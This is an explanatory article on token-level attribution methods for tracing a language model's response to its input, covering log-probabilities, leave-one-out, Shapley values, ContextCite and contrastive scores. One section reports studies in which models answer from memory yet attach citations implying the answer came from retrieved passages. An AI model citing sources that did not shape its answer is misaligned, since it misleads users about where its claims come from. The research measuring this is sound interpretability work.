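# Token-level attribution for explaining language model responses, and how often to sample it

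## What token-level attribution measures

Token-level attribution is a family of methods for tracing a language model's response back to the model's input text. These methods divide the text into sources and give each source an attribution score, which measures how much it raised or lowered the model's score for the response. A source can be as small as a single token (a word or piece of a word) or as large as a sentence or passage.

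Suppose an analyst gives an assistant a company's annual report and asks how much operating profit the company made in 2025. Page 12 has the sentence "Operating profit rose to 4.1 million euros, from 3.6 million in 2024." The assistant replies that operating profit in 2025 was 3.6 million. A reviewer can tell from page 12 that the figure is wrong, but she cannot see which words led to it. The model may have picked the wrong number from that sentence, taken it from a badly laid-out table forty pages later, or followed an earlier mistake in its own answer. It may also have ignored the report and produced a figure it learned in training. The reviewer needs to know the cause to choose a fix, because reformatting the table won't help if the model never used it.

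### Writing one token at a time

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts the usual size at 50,000 to 100,000, including common words such as "the", prefixes such as "re" and punctuation marks. For any run of text, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. This raw score is the logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

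p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of the five tokens "The capital of Germany is", after which a model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a much smaller one still. If those three were the whole vocabulary and had logits of 6, 3 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change them. A change in one token's logit therefore means little unless we know how the other tokens' logits changed.

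The software that runs the model now picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and appends it to the text. Then the calculation starts again on the longer text. From the second token onwards, the model's input includes its own output so far, the generated prefix, along with the user's question and documents. The prompt is just the first part of the sequence and, as Krishnamurthy remarks, has no special status once generation begins. A response of 200 tokens is 200 predictions, each with a slightly different input, so anyone computing attribution scores has to choose which output to explain and which inputs can receive a score.

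The probability of a whole response is the product of these single steps. With x for the input and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the response y, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives it by the chain rule of probability:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Products like this shrink fast. If each of 200 tokens had a probability of 0.9, which is high, the response as a whole would have a probability below one in a billion. People who work with these models therefore use the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability, because logarithms turn the product into a sum:

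log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. Their log-probabilities are −0.105, −0.223 and −0.693, which add up to −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36. A token with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0, and every other token has a negative one. The same addition works for part of a response. The log-probability of the phrase "3.6 million", given everything before it, is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

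A text can be scored without having the model generate it. Feeding in the question, the report and the finished response together gives the logits at every position in a single pass, provided the model's logits are accessible. The measurements in *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) depend on log-probabilities with and without the supplied documents, and the paper notes that closed frontier models do not expose these. It used open models with up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

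### Influence as a change in log-probability

What does it mean for a sentence to have influenced a response? The usual definition is about removal. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, call a set of tokens influential if taking them out would substantially affect what the model generates. Applied to a source s, this gives the simplest attribution score:

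score(s) = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x without s)

The response y is the same in both terms. The reviewer deletes a sentence from the report and measures how probable the assistant's original answer still is, rather than asking for a new answer.

Suppose the response has a probability of 0.8 with the full report and 0.2 once she has deleted the sentence on page 12. The log-probabilities are −0.223 and −1.609, so the sentence scores about 1.39. This is the logarithm of 4, because the response became four times less probable. A fall from 0.04 to 0.01 would give the same score, even though the probability would drop by only three percentage points. The score measures only the ratio, so a reader who wants to know how likely the response was to begin with also needs the two probabilities.

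*CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) counted a sentence as relevant to a statement if leaving it out changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two, a log-probability change of at least 0.69. Few sentences were relevant, even in long documents. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica with 98 sentences of context, two sentences seemed to account for most of the response.

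Scores can also be negative. If deleting a line from the summary page makes the reply "3.6 million" more probable, that line had been making the wrong figure less likely, and it might be worth finding out why its effect wasn't stronger. A score near zero means that removing this one source made little difference. The most direct way to get these scores is to delete a source and re-score the reply. Other methods estimate influence from the model's internal calculations, usually with less computation but more assumptions.

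In the reviewer's case, a score of 1.39 for the sentence on page 12 and a score near zero for the table would favour the first explanation, that the model used the right sentence but took the wrong number from it. She would still not know why it took the wrong number.

### Causing a statement and supporting it

The sentence on page 12 contradicts the wrong reply that it helped to produce. This is possible because the word "attribution" covers two relations. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to make it. The paper uses the contributive kind for training data, but tracing a response to the documents a model learned from is a separate task from input attribution,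 which scores only the text the model is given when it answers.

ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, applies the distinction to supplied documents, using a case much like the reviewer's. When a model misreads a fact and writes something false, a search for support may find nothing in the document that backs the statement. A contributive method should still find the fact that the model misread. This makes contributive methods more useful for tracing errors, but they don't replace checking whether a statement is true.

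A document can also support a statement without having influenced it. This matters to ordinary users because many assistants retrieve passages, write an answer and attach citations, and readers naturally take a citation to mean that the answer came from the cited passage. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" and cites a document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin." The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may already have had the answer from training and then attached a document that agreed. The answer and citation are the same in both cases, and the citation is correct. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization. Under their definition, a citation is faithful only if the document supports the statement and had a causal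 effect on it.

Wallat and colleagues report that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model and tighter controls. They let the model answer from five passages, copied four consecutive words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one run, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead. Citations moved for about one claim in seven on two of their three Wikipedia-based question sets, for 9.1% on the third, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. These rates are not directly comparable with the 57%, because Wallat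 and colleagues counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all answers. Both tests show that a citation can follow surface wording, but they don't show where the answer came from; the model may well have got Ledger's name from the article about him.

Abbas and colleagues tested more directly where an answer came from. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model then gave the false value, it was using the passages, and if it still gave the true one, it was relying on memory. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory, and in the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, nearly all of those claims still carried a citation. These rates are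 not fixed properties of a model, because they depend on how far the false date is from the true one. For one model with about 7 billion parameters, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect claims a model made from memory by using software that checks whether a passage supports a statement. It did no better than chance. They attribute this to the method itself, because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That explanation holds for ordinary use, where the cited passage does support the claim. In their experiment, however, the passages no longer contained the true date, so a better checker should have detected the mismatch. Removing passages and re-scoring the answer worked only somewhat better. If two passages give the same date, or the model remembers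 it, deleting one passage barely changes the answer's probability, whichever source the model relied on.

### Judging the scores, and why only some responses get them

An explanation can be convincing and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. A map that highlights "3.6 million" on page 12 would look right to a reviewer even if the model had taken the number from the table. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness themselves, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Testers therefore check the explanation against the model's behaviour. In the deletion test described in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large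 Language Models* (2026), they remove the highest-scored sources first and recompute the log-probability of the original response as they do so. If the scores are good, the log-probability falls quickly. If removing one method's top sentence lowers it by 1.39 and removing another's lowers it by 0.05, the first method has found the more influential sentence. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a text with parts removed may be unlike anything the model normally reads, and that some of the fall may come from this. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful in every case, and would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model and task.

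Scoring each sentence by deleting it takes one pass through the model per sentence, so a report of 1,000 sentences needs 1,000 passes for a single response. Scoring individual tokens takes many more. In the ContextCite experiments, Cohen-Wang and colleagues got good results from as few as 32 passes per statement by deleting random sets of sentences and fitting a simple model to the effects. But the scores apply to only one response and one input, so the work must be repeated for each new response. To avoid this repetition, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry looked for a method that learns from deletions once and then scores new responses with little computation.

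At 32 extra passes per response, an assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day would need 320,000 extra passes a day, compared with 6,400 for a sample of 200. Methods that need less computation don't reduce the time people spend reading the scores. At five minutes per response, a reviewer would need more than 800 hours to read one day's scores. So teams normally run attribution on a sample, and its size depends on how rare a fault they need to catch.

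## Stating the question before computing scores

Once the reviewer has a response, she has to decide what she wants to know about it. "Why did the assistant say 3.6 million?" could mean why the digit 3 came next, given the text before it. It could also mean which sentence of the report the figure came from, or why the assistant gave 3.6 million and not 4.1 million. These questions can have different answers, but a map of highlighted words looks much the same for all of them.

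Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for a language model have no fixed meaning until the analyst has made five choices, which together form an Attribution Contract:

- the score to explain, such as a token's logit, probability or log-probability
- what the analyst holds fixed
- the output to explain, which may be one token, a phrase or a whole response
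- the process by which the model generates text
- the sources eligible to receive credit

Holding text fixed means leaving it in the model's input and never deleting or altering it to see what happens, so it can't receive a score even though it still affects the prediction. As for the generation process, most assistants write one token after another, while diffusion language models start from a response made of blanks and fill it in over several rounds. Diffusion models have no next token to explain, so an analyst might ask which round settled the answer.

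### One translation, three questions

In Nguyen's example, a user asks for a French translation of "The dog is black" and the model writes "Le chien est noir." The analyst wants to explain "noir".

If every earlier token is eligible, the setting is local next-token attribution, and most of the credit goes to the model's own words, "Le chien est". This is reasonable because those words make an adjective likely and, since "chien" is masculine, make "noir" more likely than "noire".

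In prompt-conditioned attribution, the analyst still explains "noir" but holds "Le chien est" fixed, so only the prompt can receive credit. Most of the credit now goes to "black".

In span-level attribution, the target is the whole French sentence, and again only the prompt is eligible. A prompt word's score is how much deleting it lowers the sentence's log-probability, summed over the sentence's tokens. Suppose deleting "black" lowers the log-probability of "noir" by 4.0 and doesn't affect the other words, while deleting "dog" lowers "chien" by 3.0 and "noir" by 0.1. If the target is "noir" alone, "black" scores 4.0 and "dog" scores 0.1, but if the target is the whole sentence, "black" still scores 4.0 and "dog" scores 3.1. When the target is only part of a response, such as "3.6 million", Cohen-Wang and colleagues hold fixed whatever the model wrote before it.

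Holding the generated prefix fixed can hide the source of a repeated figure. If the assistant gives the figure in its first sentence and repeats it in its last, it can copy the second "3.6 million" from its own reply. Deleting page 12 would then barely change the probability of the repeat, even if page 12 led to the first appearance, so she should explain the first appearance instead.

### The self-attribution fallacy

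Nguyen calls reading a local next-token map as if it were about the prompt the "self-attribution fallacy". Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a fact that the document doesn't contain. An analyst runs an attribution method on the invented word, allowing it to assign credit to both the document and the summary written so far. Most of the credit goes to the words just before the invented one, and little goes to the document. The analyst commits the fallacy when she concludes that the document had nothing to do with the error.

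The map doesn't support that conclusion. The preceding words nearly always help to predict the next one, if only through grammar, so they could score highly even if a passage in the document had triggered the error. To learn about the document, she has to hold the summary so far fixed and score only the document. Her choice of map affects what she would try to fix, since she would look at how the model generates text if she used the first map and at a particular passage if she used the second.

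Nguyen measured how much credit a model's own words can receive, using a small open model, OLMoE-1B-7B, and 120 questions from Natural Questions, a public question-answering dataset. Answers were at most 16 tokens long. When all tokens were eligible for credit, the generated prefix (the part of the answer already written) received 29% of it, based on the absolute values of the scores. The question received 25%, and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) 10%. The other 36% went to template tokens, the markers that chat software puts around each turn, and much of that went to a single marker at the start of the text, which carries no content. Without the template tokens, the same scores would give 45% to the prefix, 39% to the question and 16% to the system prompt. Readers therefore need to know what went into the total to interpret a percentage of credit.

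Nguyen then held the prefix fixed and ranked the prompt tokens again. The new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the old one, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On average, fewer than three of the top five prompt tokens stayed in the top five. Holding the prefix fixed had therefore changed which words of the prompt seemed to matter, as well as removing the prefix's share of the total.

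### Which number to explain

The choice of score had a similar effect. Nguyen kept the target token the same and ranked the prompt tokens by their influence on its logit, its log-probability and its probability. The correlation was 0.57 between the logit and log-probability rankings, 0.62 between the logit and probability rankings, and 0.47 between the log-probability and probability rankings.

The logit differs from the other two because it does not depend on the competing tokens. In the earlier example, "Berlin", "Bonn" and "Paris" have logits of 6, 3 and 0. If deleting a sentence lowers all three by 2, the sentence scores 2 on Berlin's logit but 0 on its log-probability, because Berlin's probability does not change. If deleting another sentence raises only Bonn's logit, from 3 to 6, that sentence scores 0 on Berlin's logit but 0.64 on its log-probability, because Berlin's probability falls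 from 0.95 to 0.50.

Probability and log-probability rise and fall together, so it is more surprising that they rank the sources differently. They give the same ranking if the reviewer deletes one source at a time, because both then depend only on how probable the answer is after each deletion. But Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity at many points between a blank input and the real one. Using probability gives more weight to the points where the token is already likely, and this can change the order of the sources.

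The study is small. It used one attribution method, short answers and, for these comparisons, one model, so the exact correlations probably won't carry over to other models or to long responses. Nguyen also found that Integrated Gradients was numerically unreliable on this kind of model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, so calculation error may account for some of the reshuffling. These limitations don't affect the Berlin example, which is reason enough to record which score was used.

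For a phrase or a whole response, the analyst also has to choose between summing the tokens' log-probabilities and averaging them. The choice doesn't affect the ranking for a single response, but it matters when comparing responses of different lengths. A total drop of 1.39 is an average of 0.35 per token in a four-token answer, but only 0.007 in a 200-token one.

### Why this token and not that one

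The reviewer asked why the assistant wrote "3.6 million", but she probably wants to know why it wrote that instead of "4.1 million". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted attribution methods to such questions. They call the predicted token the target and the alternative the foil.

Yin and Neubig start from the unfinished sentence "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2, an early language model, continues with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods often give the most credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word helps because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" end that way too. When they asked why the model wrote "barking" instead of "crying", "dog" stood out, and when the alternative was "walking", "stop" did.

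With a for the target and b for the foil, the contrastive score of a source s is the change in the gap between them:

score(s) = [log p(a) − log p(b)] − [log p(a without s) − log p(b without s)]

Here "a without s" means token a when the input omits source s. Both tokens are candidates for the same position, so the softmax denominator cancels and the gap between them is the same in logits as in log-probabilities.

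Suppose the assistant writes the figure digit by digit, and gives "3" a probability of 0.8 and "4" a probability of 0.16. Deleting the sentence on page 12 lowers these to 0.2 and 0.04. The ordinary score for "3" is 1.39, but the contrastive score is 0 because "3" is five times as probable as "4" both before and after the deletion. The sentence contains both figures and made both more likely, so it explains why one of them appeared but not why it was the wrong one. Now suppose the page has a heading, "Results for 2024", and that deleting it instead changes the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.56. The heading's ordinary score is 0.69 and its contrastive score is 1.95, the logarithm of 7. On these numbers, the heading explains why the assistant wrote the wrong figure.

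Yin and Neubig tested whether such explanations help people predict a model's choices. Ten graduate students saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 gave a higher probability. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 63.1% with ordinary deletion scores and 64.6% with contrastive ones. The share of explanations they called useful rose much more, from 46.5% to 64.9%. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant but small, and people were poor judges of how much an explanation helped them.

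A contrastive question needs a sensible foil. Asking why the model wrote "3.6" and not "4.1" is different from asking why it wrote "3.6" and not "the report does not say". For wrong answers, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the first token where the response goes wrong as the target, and accepts a foil only if substituting it leads to a correct answer.

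### Words or sentences as sources

The reviewer must also decide how finely to divide the report. Sentences are easier to read than tokens and there are fewer of them, but the heading example shows how much can depend on a few words. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that sentence-level attribution of a response is too coarse when a user wants the origin of one number, year or name.

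*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) scores sentences first and then splits a few of them into phrases or words. For a report of 1,000 sentences with 25 words each, deleting each word in turn would take 25,000 passes through the model. Deleting each sentence in turn and then each word of the three highest-scoring sentences would take 1,075. However, a sentence whose words have opposing effects can score near zero and never be split. The sentence on page 12 in the contrastive example would be missed this way. The reviewer can guard against this by also splitting every sentence that contains either figure.

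Some methods compute a score for each token and then pool these into sentence scores, and the pooling rule can decide the ranking. Suppose each token scores 0.05 in a 40-token sentence and 0.3 in a four-token sentence. Summing ranks the long sentence first, 2.0 to 1.2, while averaging ranks the short one first, 0.3 to 0.05. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses averages. A method that deletes text avoids the problem because it can delete the whole sentence and measure the effect directly.

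The best size of text unit also depends on the method. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) traced statements back through conversations, comparing words with sentences on about 60 statements from each of two datasets. One method averaged the model's attention weights, internal numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. It recovered the links between turns better with sentences, by 0.16 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest this is because attention concentrates on punctuation and other uninformative tokens, and using whole sentences evens this out. Another method, which repeatedly samples parts of the context, did better with words but needed far more passes.

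### What "without" means

Every score compares the real input with a baseline, which so far has been the same text with something deleted. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also delete text, though they note that a placeholder could replace it. Deletion is simple, but it can leave odd sentences. Removing "green" from "He is a green hand" leaves "He is a hand", which means something else.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses that sentence to argue for replacing the word with a special mask token, which it says removes the word's meaning without giving the model unfamiliar input. This argument works better for models trained to fill in masks than for the usual assistant, which learned to continue ordinary text. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, instead blocks the model's attention to the missing token.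 It objects that substitutes such as an average token or a blacked-out image replace the missing information with other information.

Gradient methods often use a baseline in which every token's internal representation is zero. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports an example in which this baseline attributed far too much influence to early tokens and hid the decisive word, "Columbia". *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, replaces the user's text with filler tokens and the image with a black one, but keeps the template tokens. A token that is the same in the input and the baseline receives no credit, so keeping the template tokens seems sensible given how much credit they received in Nguyen's measurement.

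The baseline also determines what the scores add up to. If a method satisfies completeness, the total is the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on the baseline. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masks the whole prompt, so its scores add up to the effect of inserting the prompt. If the baseline blanked only the report, the scores would add up to the effect of the report.

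In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a case in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one reversed the sign of most scores. They consider this a failure only if the researcher conceals the baseline or presents the scores as the only correct ones. Different baselines test different things. If the reviewer deletes "2025" from "How much operating profit did the company make in 2025?", she learns what naming a year contributed, whereas changing it to "2024" shows her whether the specific year affected the answer. The second test is more useful here because 3.6 million is the right answer for 2024.

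### Scoring the old answer or generating a new one

After changing the input, the reviewer can either measure the original reply's new probability or have the assistant answer again. Nguyen treats these as separate contracts. All the examples above rescore the original reply, as do the experiments in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*.

Rescoring can show that the probability of the reply "3.6 million" fell from 0.8 to 0.2 without the sentence on page 12, but not which answers replaced it. If the reviewer generated 100 new answers, she might find that 20 still gave 3.6 million, 70 gave 4.1 million and 10 said that the report had no such figure. Or she might find 80 answers with some other wrong number.

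The two measurements can also disagree. Rescoring measures the probability of the exact wording, so the old reply may become much less probable only because the assistant is now more likely to write "profit came to 3.6 million". And if the software always picks the most probable token, it will still produce a one-token answer whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55, although the answer's source had a real effect.

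Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared rankings based on the log-probability of the original output with rankings based on how closely a regenerated output resembled it. The log-probability rankings clearly differed from the rest, and in tests on a small summarisation model they performed best across three measures of quality. The researchers recommend log-probabilities where the model provides them. But in their survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more respondents thought that a similarity-based method better explained how the model had produced its summary. Those responses are judgements of plausibility and don't outweigh the tests. If a provider returns only text, only the similarity-based rankings can be computed.

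Regenerating is also the right choice when the question is about what the model tends to do. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain of reasoning is not enough to show what drives a model's decisions, because the model could have produced many others. They generated 100 continuations for each sentence they tested. This takes far more computation than rescoring. Generating 100 new answers of 200 tokens each requires 20,000 predictions, made one after another within each answer, while rescoring takes a single pass. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports both measures. For a complaint about one reply, the reviewer should start by rescoring it. To find out whether removing the heading would fix the problem for other users, she then needs to generate new answers.

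### A record to fill in first

Sarpong and Commey end their survey with a ten-item reporting checklist. It covers the model and the score, the sources and how the scores are displayed, the baseline, the meaning of "absent", the sampling or calculation path, the method's mathematical guarantees, its approximation error, a sanity check, a test of faithfulness or stability, and the known weaknesses. They offer the checklist as a proposal and treat attribution for large language models as an open problem. Their two worked examples are a credit-risk model and an image classifier, neither of which generates text that becomes part of its own input. A record for language models therefore also needs to state what the analyst holds fixed and whether she rescores the old response or generates a new one, both of which are entries in Nguyen's contract.

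The reviewer should fill in the record before she sees any scores. Otherwise she could keep changing the settings until the sentence she already suspected gets a high score. For the wrong profit figure, the record might read as follows.

| Entry | The reviewer's choice |
|---|---|
| Question | Why did the assistant write 3.6 million and not 4.1 million? |
| Model and response | Model version, generation settings, full input and the reply exactly as sent |
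| Target | The digit "3" where the figure first appears |
| Score | Log-probability of "3" minus log-probability of "4" |
| Held fixed | System prompt, template tokens, user's question and the reply up to the figure |
| Eligible sources | The text of the annual report, including headings and tables |
| Source size | Sentences, headings and table rows; then single words in the top three and in any source containing either figure |
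| Baseline | The same report with the source deleted; repeat the top results with a neutral placeholder |
| Old or new response | Rescore the old one; generate new answers only to test a fix |
| Method and budget | One deletion at a time, one pass each, no random sampling |
| Display | Signed scores, not rescaled |
| Planned check | Deletion test, compared with deleting sources in random order |
| Known weakness | If the report gives the same figure twice, deleting one copy may change little |

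## Measuring influence by removing parts of the input

The reviewer plans to delete one source at a time, which can miss the influence of a figure that the report states twice. Other methods delete several sources at once. All these methods use ablation, which means removing or masking part of the input and measuring how the model's score for the same output changes. They differ in which combinations of sources they remove and how they turn the measurements into one score per source.

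### One source at a time

Leave-one-out is the simplest method, and it produced the deletion scores in the earlier examples. The reviewer rescores the original reply once for each source, with only that source missing. Scoring d sources takes d + 1 passes, including one on the full report. In one test set that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, each context is a Wikipedia article, with 166 sentences on average and 872 in the longest.

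Leave-one-out removes only one source at a time, so it can miss the combined effects of sources. Suppose an answer depends on just two sources, A and B. The table shows the answer's probability in three cases and the resulting scores, which are differences in probability rather than log-probability to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Case | Both present | Only A | Only B | Neither | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each |
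|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either source is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The model needs both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Each helps separately | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Suppose a response has probability 0.9 when the input contains sources A and B, and 0.1 when it contains neither. If either source is enough, deleting only A or only B leaves the probability at 0.9, so both score zero even though deleting both would lower it by 0.8. If both sources are required, deleting either one lowers the probability by 0.8, so the two scores add up to 1.6, twice the effect of deleting both.

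### Averaging over every combination

The last column gives Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members. When sources are added one at a time, starting from none, each one changes the answer's probability by an amount that can depend on the order. A source's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders.

If either source is enough, the one added first contributes 0.8 and the other contributes nothing, so each averages 0.4 across the two orders. If both are necessary, the first contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.8, so each again averages 0.4.

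For d sources, write v(S) for the model's score when only the sources in the set S are present, and |S| for the number of sources in S. The Shapley value of source s is then

φ(s) = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with s) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain s. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in S come before s.

Shapley values satisfy completeness, so in each row of the table they add up to 0.8, the joint effect of the two sources. But they are identical in all three rows, so the reviewer can't use them to tell whether two sources duplicate each other, depend on each other or work separately. Leave-one-out scores can help because, with two sources, they add up to less than the joint effect if the sources duplicate each other, and to more if the model needs both.

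The exact calculation needs one pass for every combination of sources, or 2^d passes for d sources. Ten sources need 1,024 passes and twenty need more than a million, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample of combinations. The reviewer can still do the exact calculation for a short list. If she picks five suspect sentences and leaves the rest of the report in place, she needs only 32 passes, though she will miss any copy of the figure outside those five.

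### Fitting a simple model to random ablations

LIME, a method from 2016 for explaining classifiers, deletes random sets of sources and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula is called a surrogate, because it stands in for the language model when predicting the effect of a deletion:

predicted score = b + the sum of the weights of the sources that remain

The weights serve as attribution scores. LIME pays more attention to ablations that stay close to the original input.

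Fitting this formula to the four probabilities in the table's first row, counting each equally, gives each source a weight of 0.4 and sets b to 0.3. The surrogate then predicts 0.3 with neither source, 0.7 with one and 1.1 with both. A probability of 1.1 is impossible, and the other predictions are wrong too, because adding separate effects cannot describe two sources that duplicate each other.

ContextCite, a 2024 method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, avoids impossible probabilities by predicting the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value. They call this the "logit-scaled" probability, but it differs from the logits that a model gives to possible next tokens. On this scale, the surrogate predicts probabilities of 0.25, 0.75 and 0.96 for the same example, which are possible but still wrong.

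The full algorithm has six steps:

1. Divide the context into d sources and choose the number of ablations, n.
2. For each ablation, keep or delete every source at random, with equal chances. Record the result as a list v₁, …, v_d, with 1 for a source that stays and 0 for one that goes.
3. Run the model on the remaining sources, the question and the original response, and compute the response's probability p.
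4. Convert p to log-odds, g = ln(p / (1 − p)).
5. After n ablations, find the constant b and the weights w₁, …, w_d that minimise (1/2n) × Σ (g − b − w₁v₁ − … − w_d v_d)² + λ × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|), where the sum Σ runs over the ablations.
6. Use the weights as the attribution scores.

The first part of the formula in step 5 measures how badly the surrogate predicts the log-odds. The second part, the LASSO penalty, grows with the size of the weights, so it pushes the weights of unimportant sources to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.01.

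The Antarctica example used 32 ablations on a context of 98 sentences. A random ablation deletes about half the sentences, so each sentence is missing from about 16 of the 32, and every ablation gives some information about all 98. The measured log-odds fell into four groups, depending on which of the two decisive sentences were present. The effect of deleting both was roughly the sum of the effects of deleting each one. This is like the third row of the table, where a linear surrogate works well.

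A small number of ablations is enough because few of the sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a mathematical result that the number needed grows in proportion to k × log d, where k is the number of relevant sentences and d is the total number. Going from 98 sentences to 1,000 would raise the number of ablations by about half, while doubling the number of relevant sentences would double it. The same passes can be used to attribute every statement in the response, since each pass gives the probabilities of all the response's tokens.

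Repetition is a problem here too. If the model can take a figure from any of five places, its answer changes only when all five are deleted, which happens in about one random ablation in 32. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear surrogate to fail in such cases, and they suggest checking whether it predicts the results of a few held-out ablations.

The reviewer can also search the report for every mention of 3.6 million, treat them all as one source and delete them together.

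### Two ways to compare methods

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged the scores by two measures. The top-k drop turns the deletion test into a single number, for a chosen number of sources k:

top-k drop = log p(response | full context) − log p(response | context without the top k sources)

A larger drop is better. For k = 1, no method can beat leave-one-out, which tries every source and finds the one with the largest individual effect. For larger k, other methods can beat it. When either of two sources is enough to support the response, leave-one-out scores both at zero and may rank them below sources that hardly matter. A method that ranks the two first gets a top-2 drop of ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20.

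The linear datamodeling score tests whether attribution scores predict the effects of random deletions. The tester draws several random ablations and, for each one, adds up the scores of the remaining sources. She then computes the Spearman correlation between these sums and the response's actual probabilities, which measures how well their orders match. Suppose three sources have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and four ablations keep only the first, only the second, the first two, and only the third. The sums are 2, 1, 3 and 0. If the measured probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1, the order matches and the correlation is 1. If the first two probabilities were swapped, it would be 0.8.

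Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran these tests on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for answering questions and one for summarising news, with the open models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 ablations, ContextCite consistently matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. Using up to 256 ablations could improve its results further. ContextCite's predictions were less accurate when they used single words as sources. They suggest that a statement may depend on many individual words, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do.

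These results are a starting point from 2024, on small models, and Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry have since developed a cheaper method, AT2.

### Deleting less text at a time

ContextCite's random ablations each remove about half of the input. With 98 sentences, an ablation usually leaves between 39 and 59, so the surrogate is fitted to the model's behavior on these partial documents, while the reviewer wants to know how the model behaves on the full one.

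MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, scores sentences first and then splits a few of them. Its altered inputs stay closer to the original input. It can use leave-one-out or either of two other methods, C-LIME and L-SHAP. C-LIME fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does, but deletes only a few sources at once. It uses about five or ten ablations per source, whereas LIME by default uses thousands regardless of input length. L-SHAP estimates Shapley values by deleting only sources close to the one it is scoring, which requires fewer passes but would miss a duplicate thirty pages away.

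| Method | What it deletes | Passes for 98 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Each sentence alone | 99 |
| Exact Shapley values | Every combination | About 3 × 10²⁹ |
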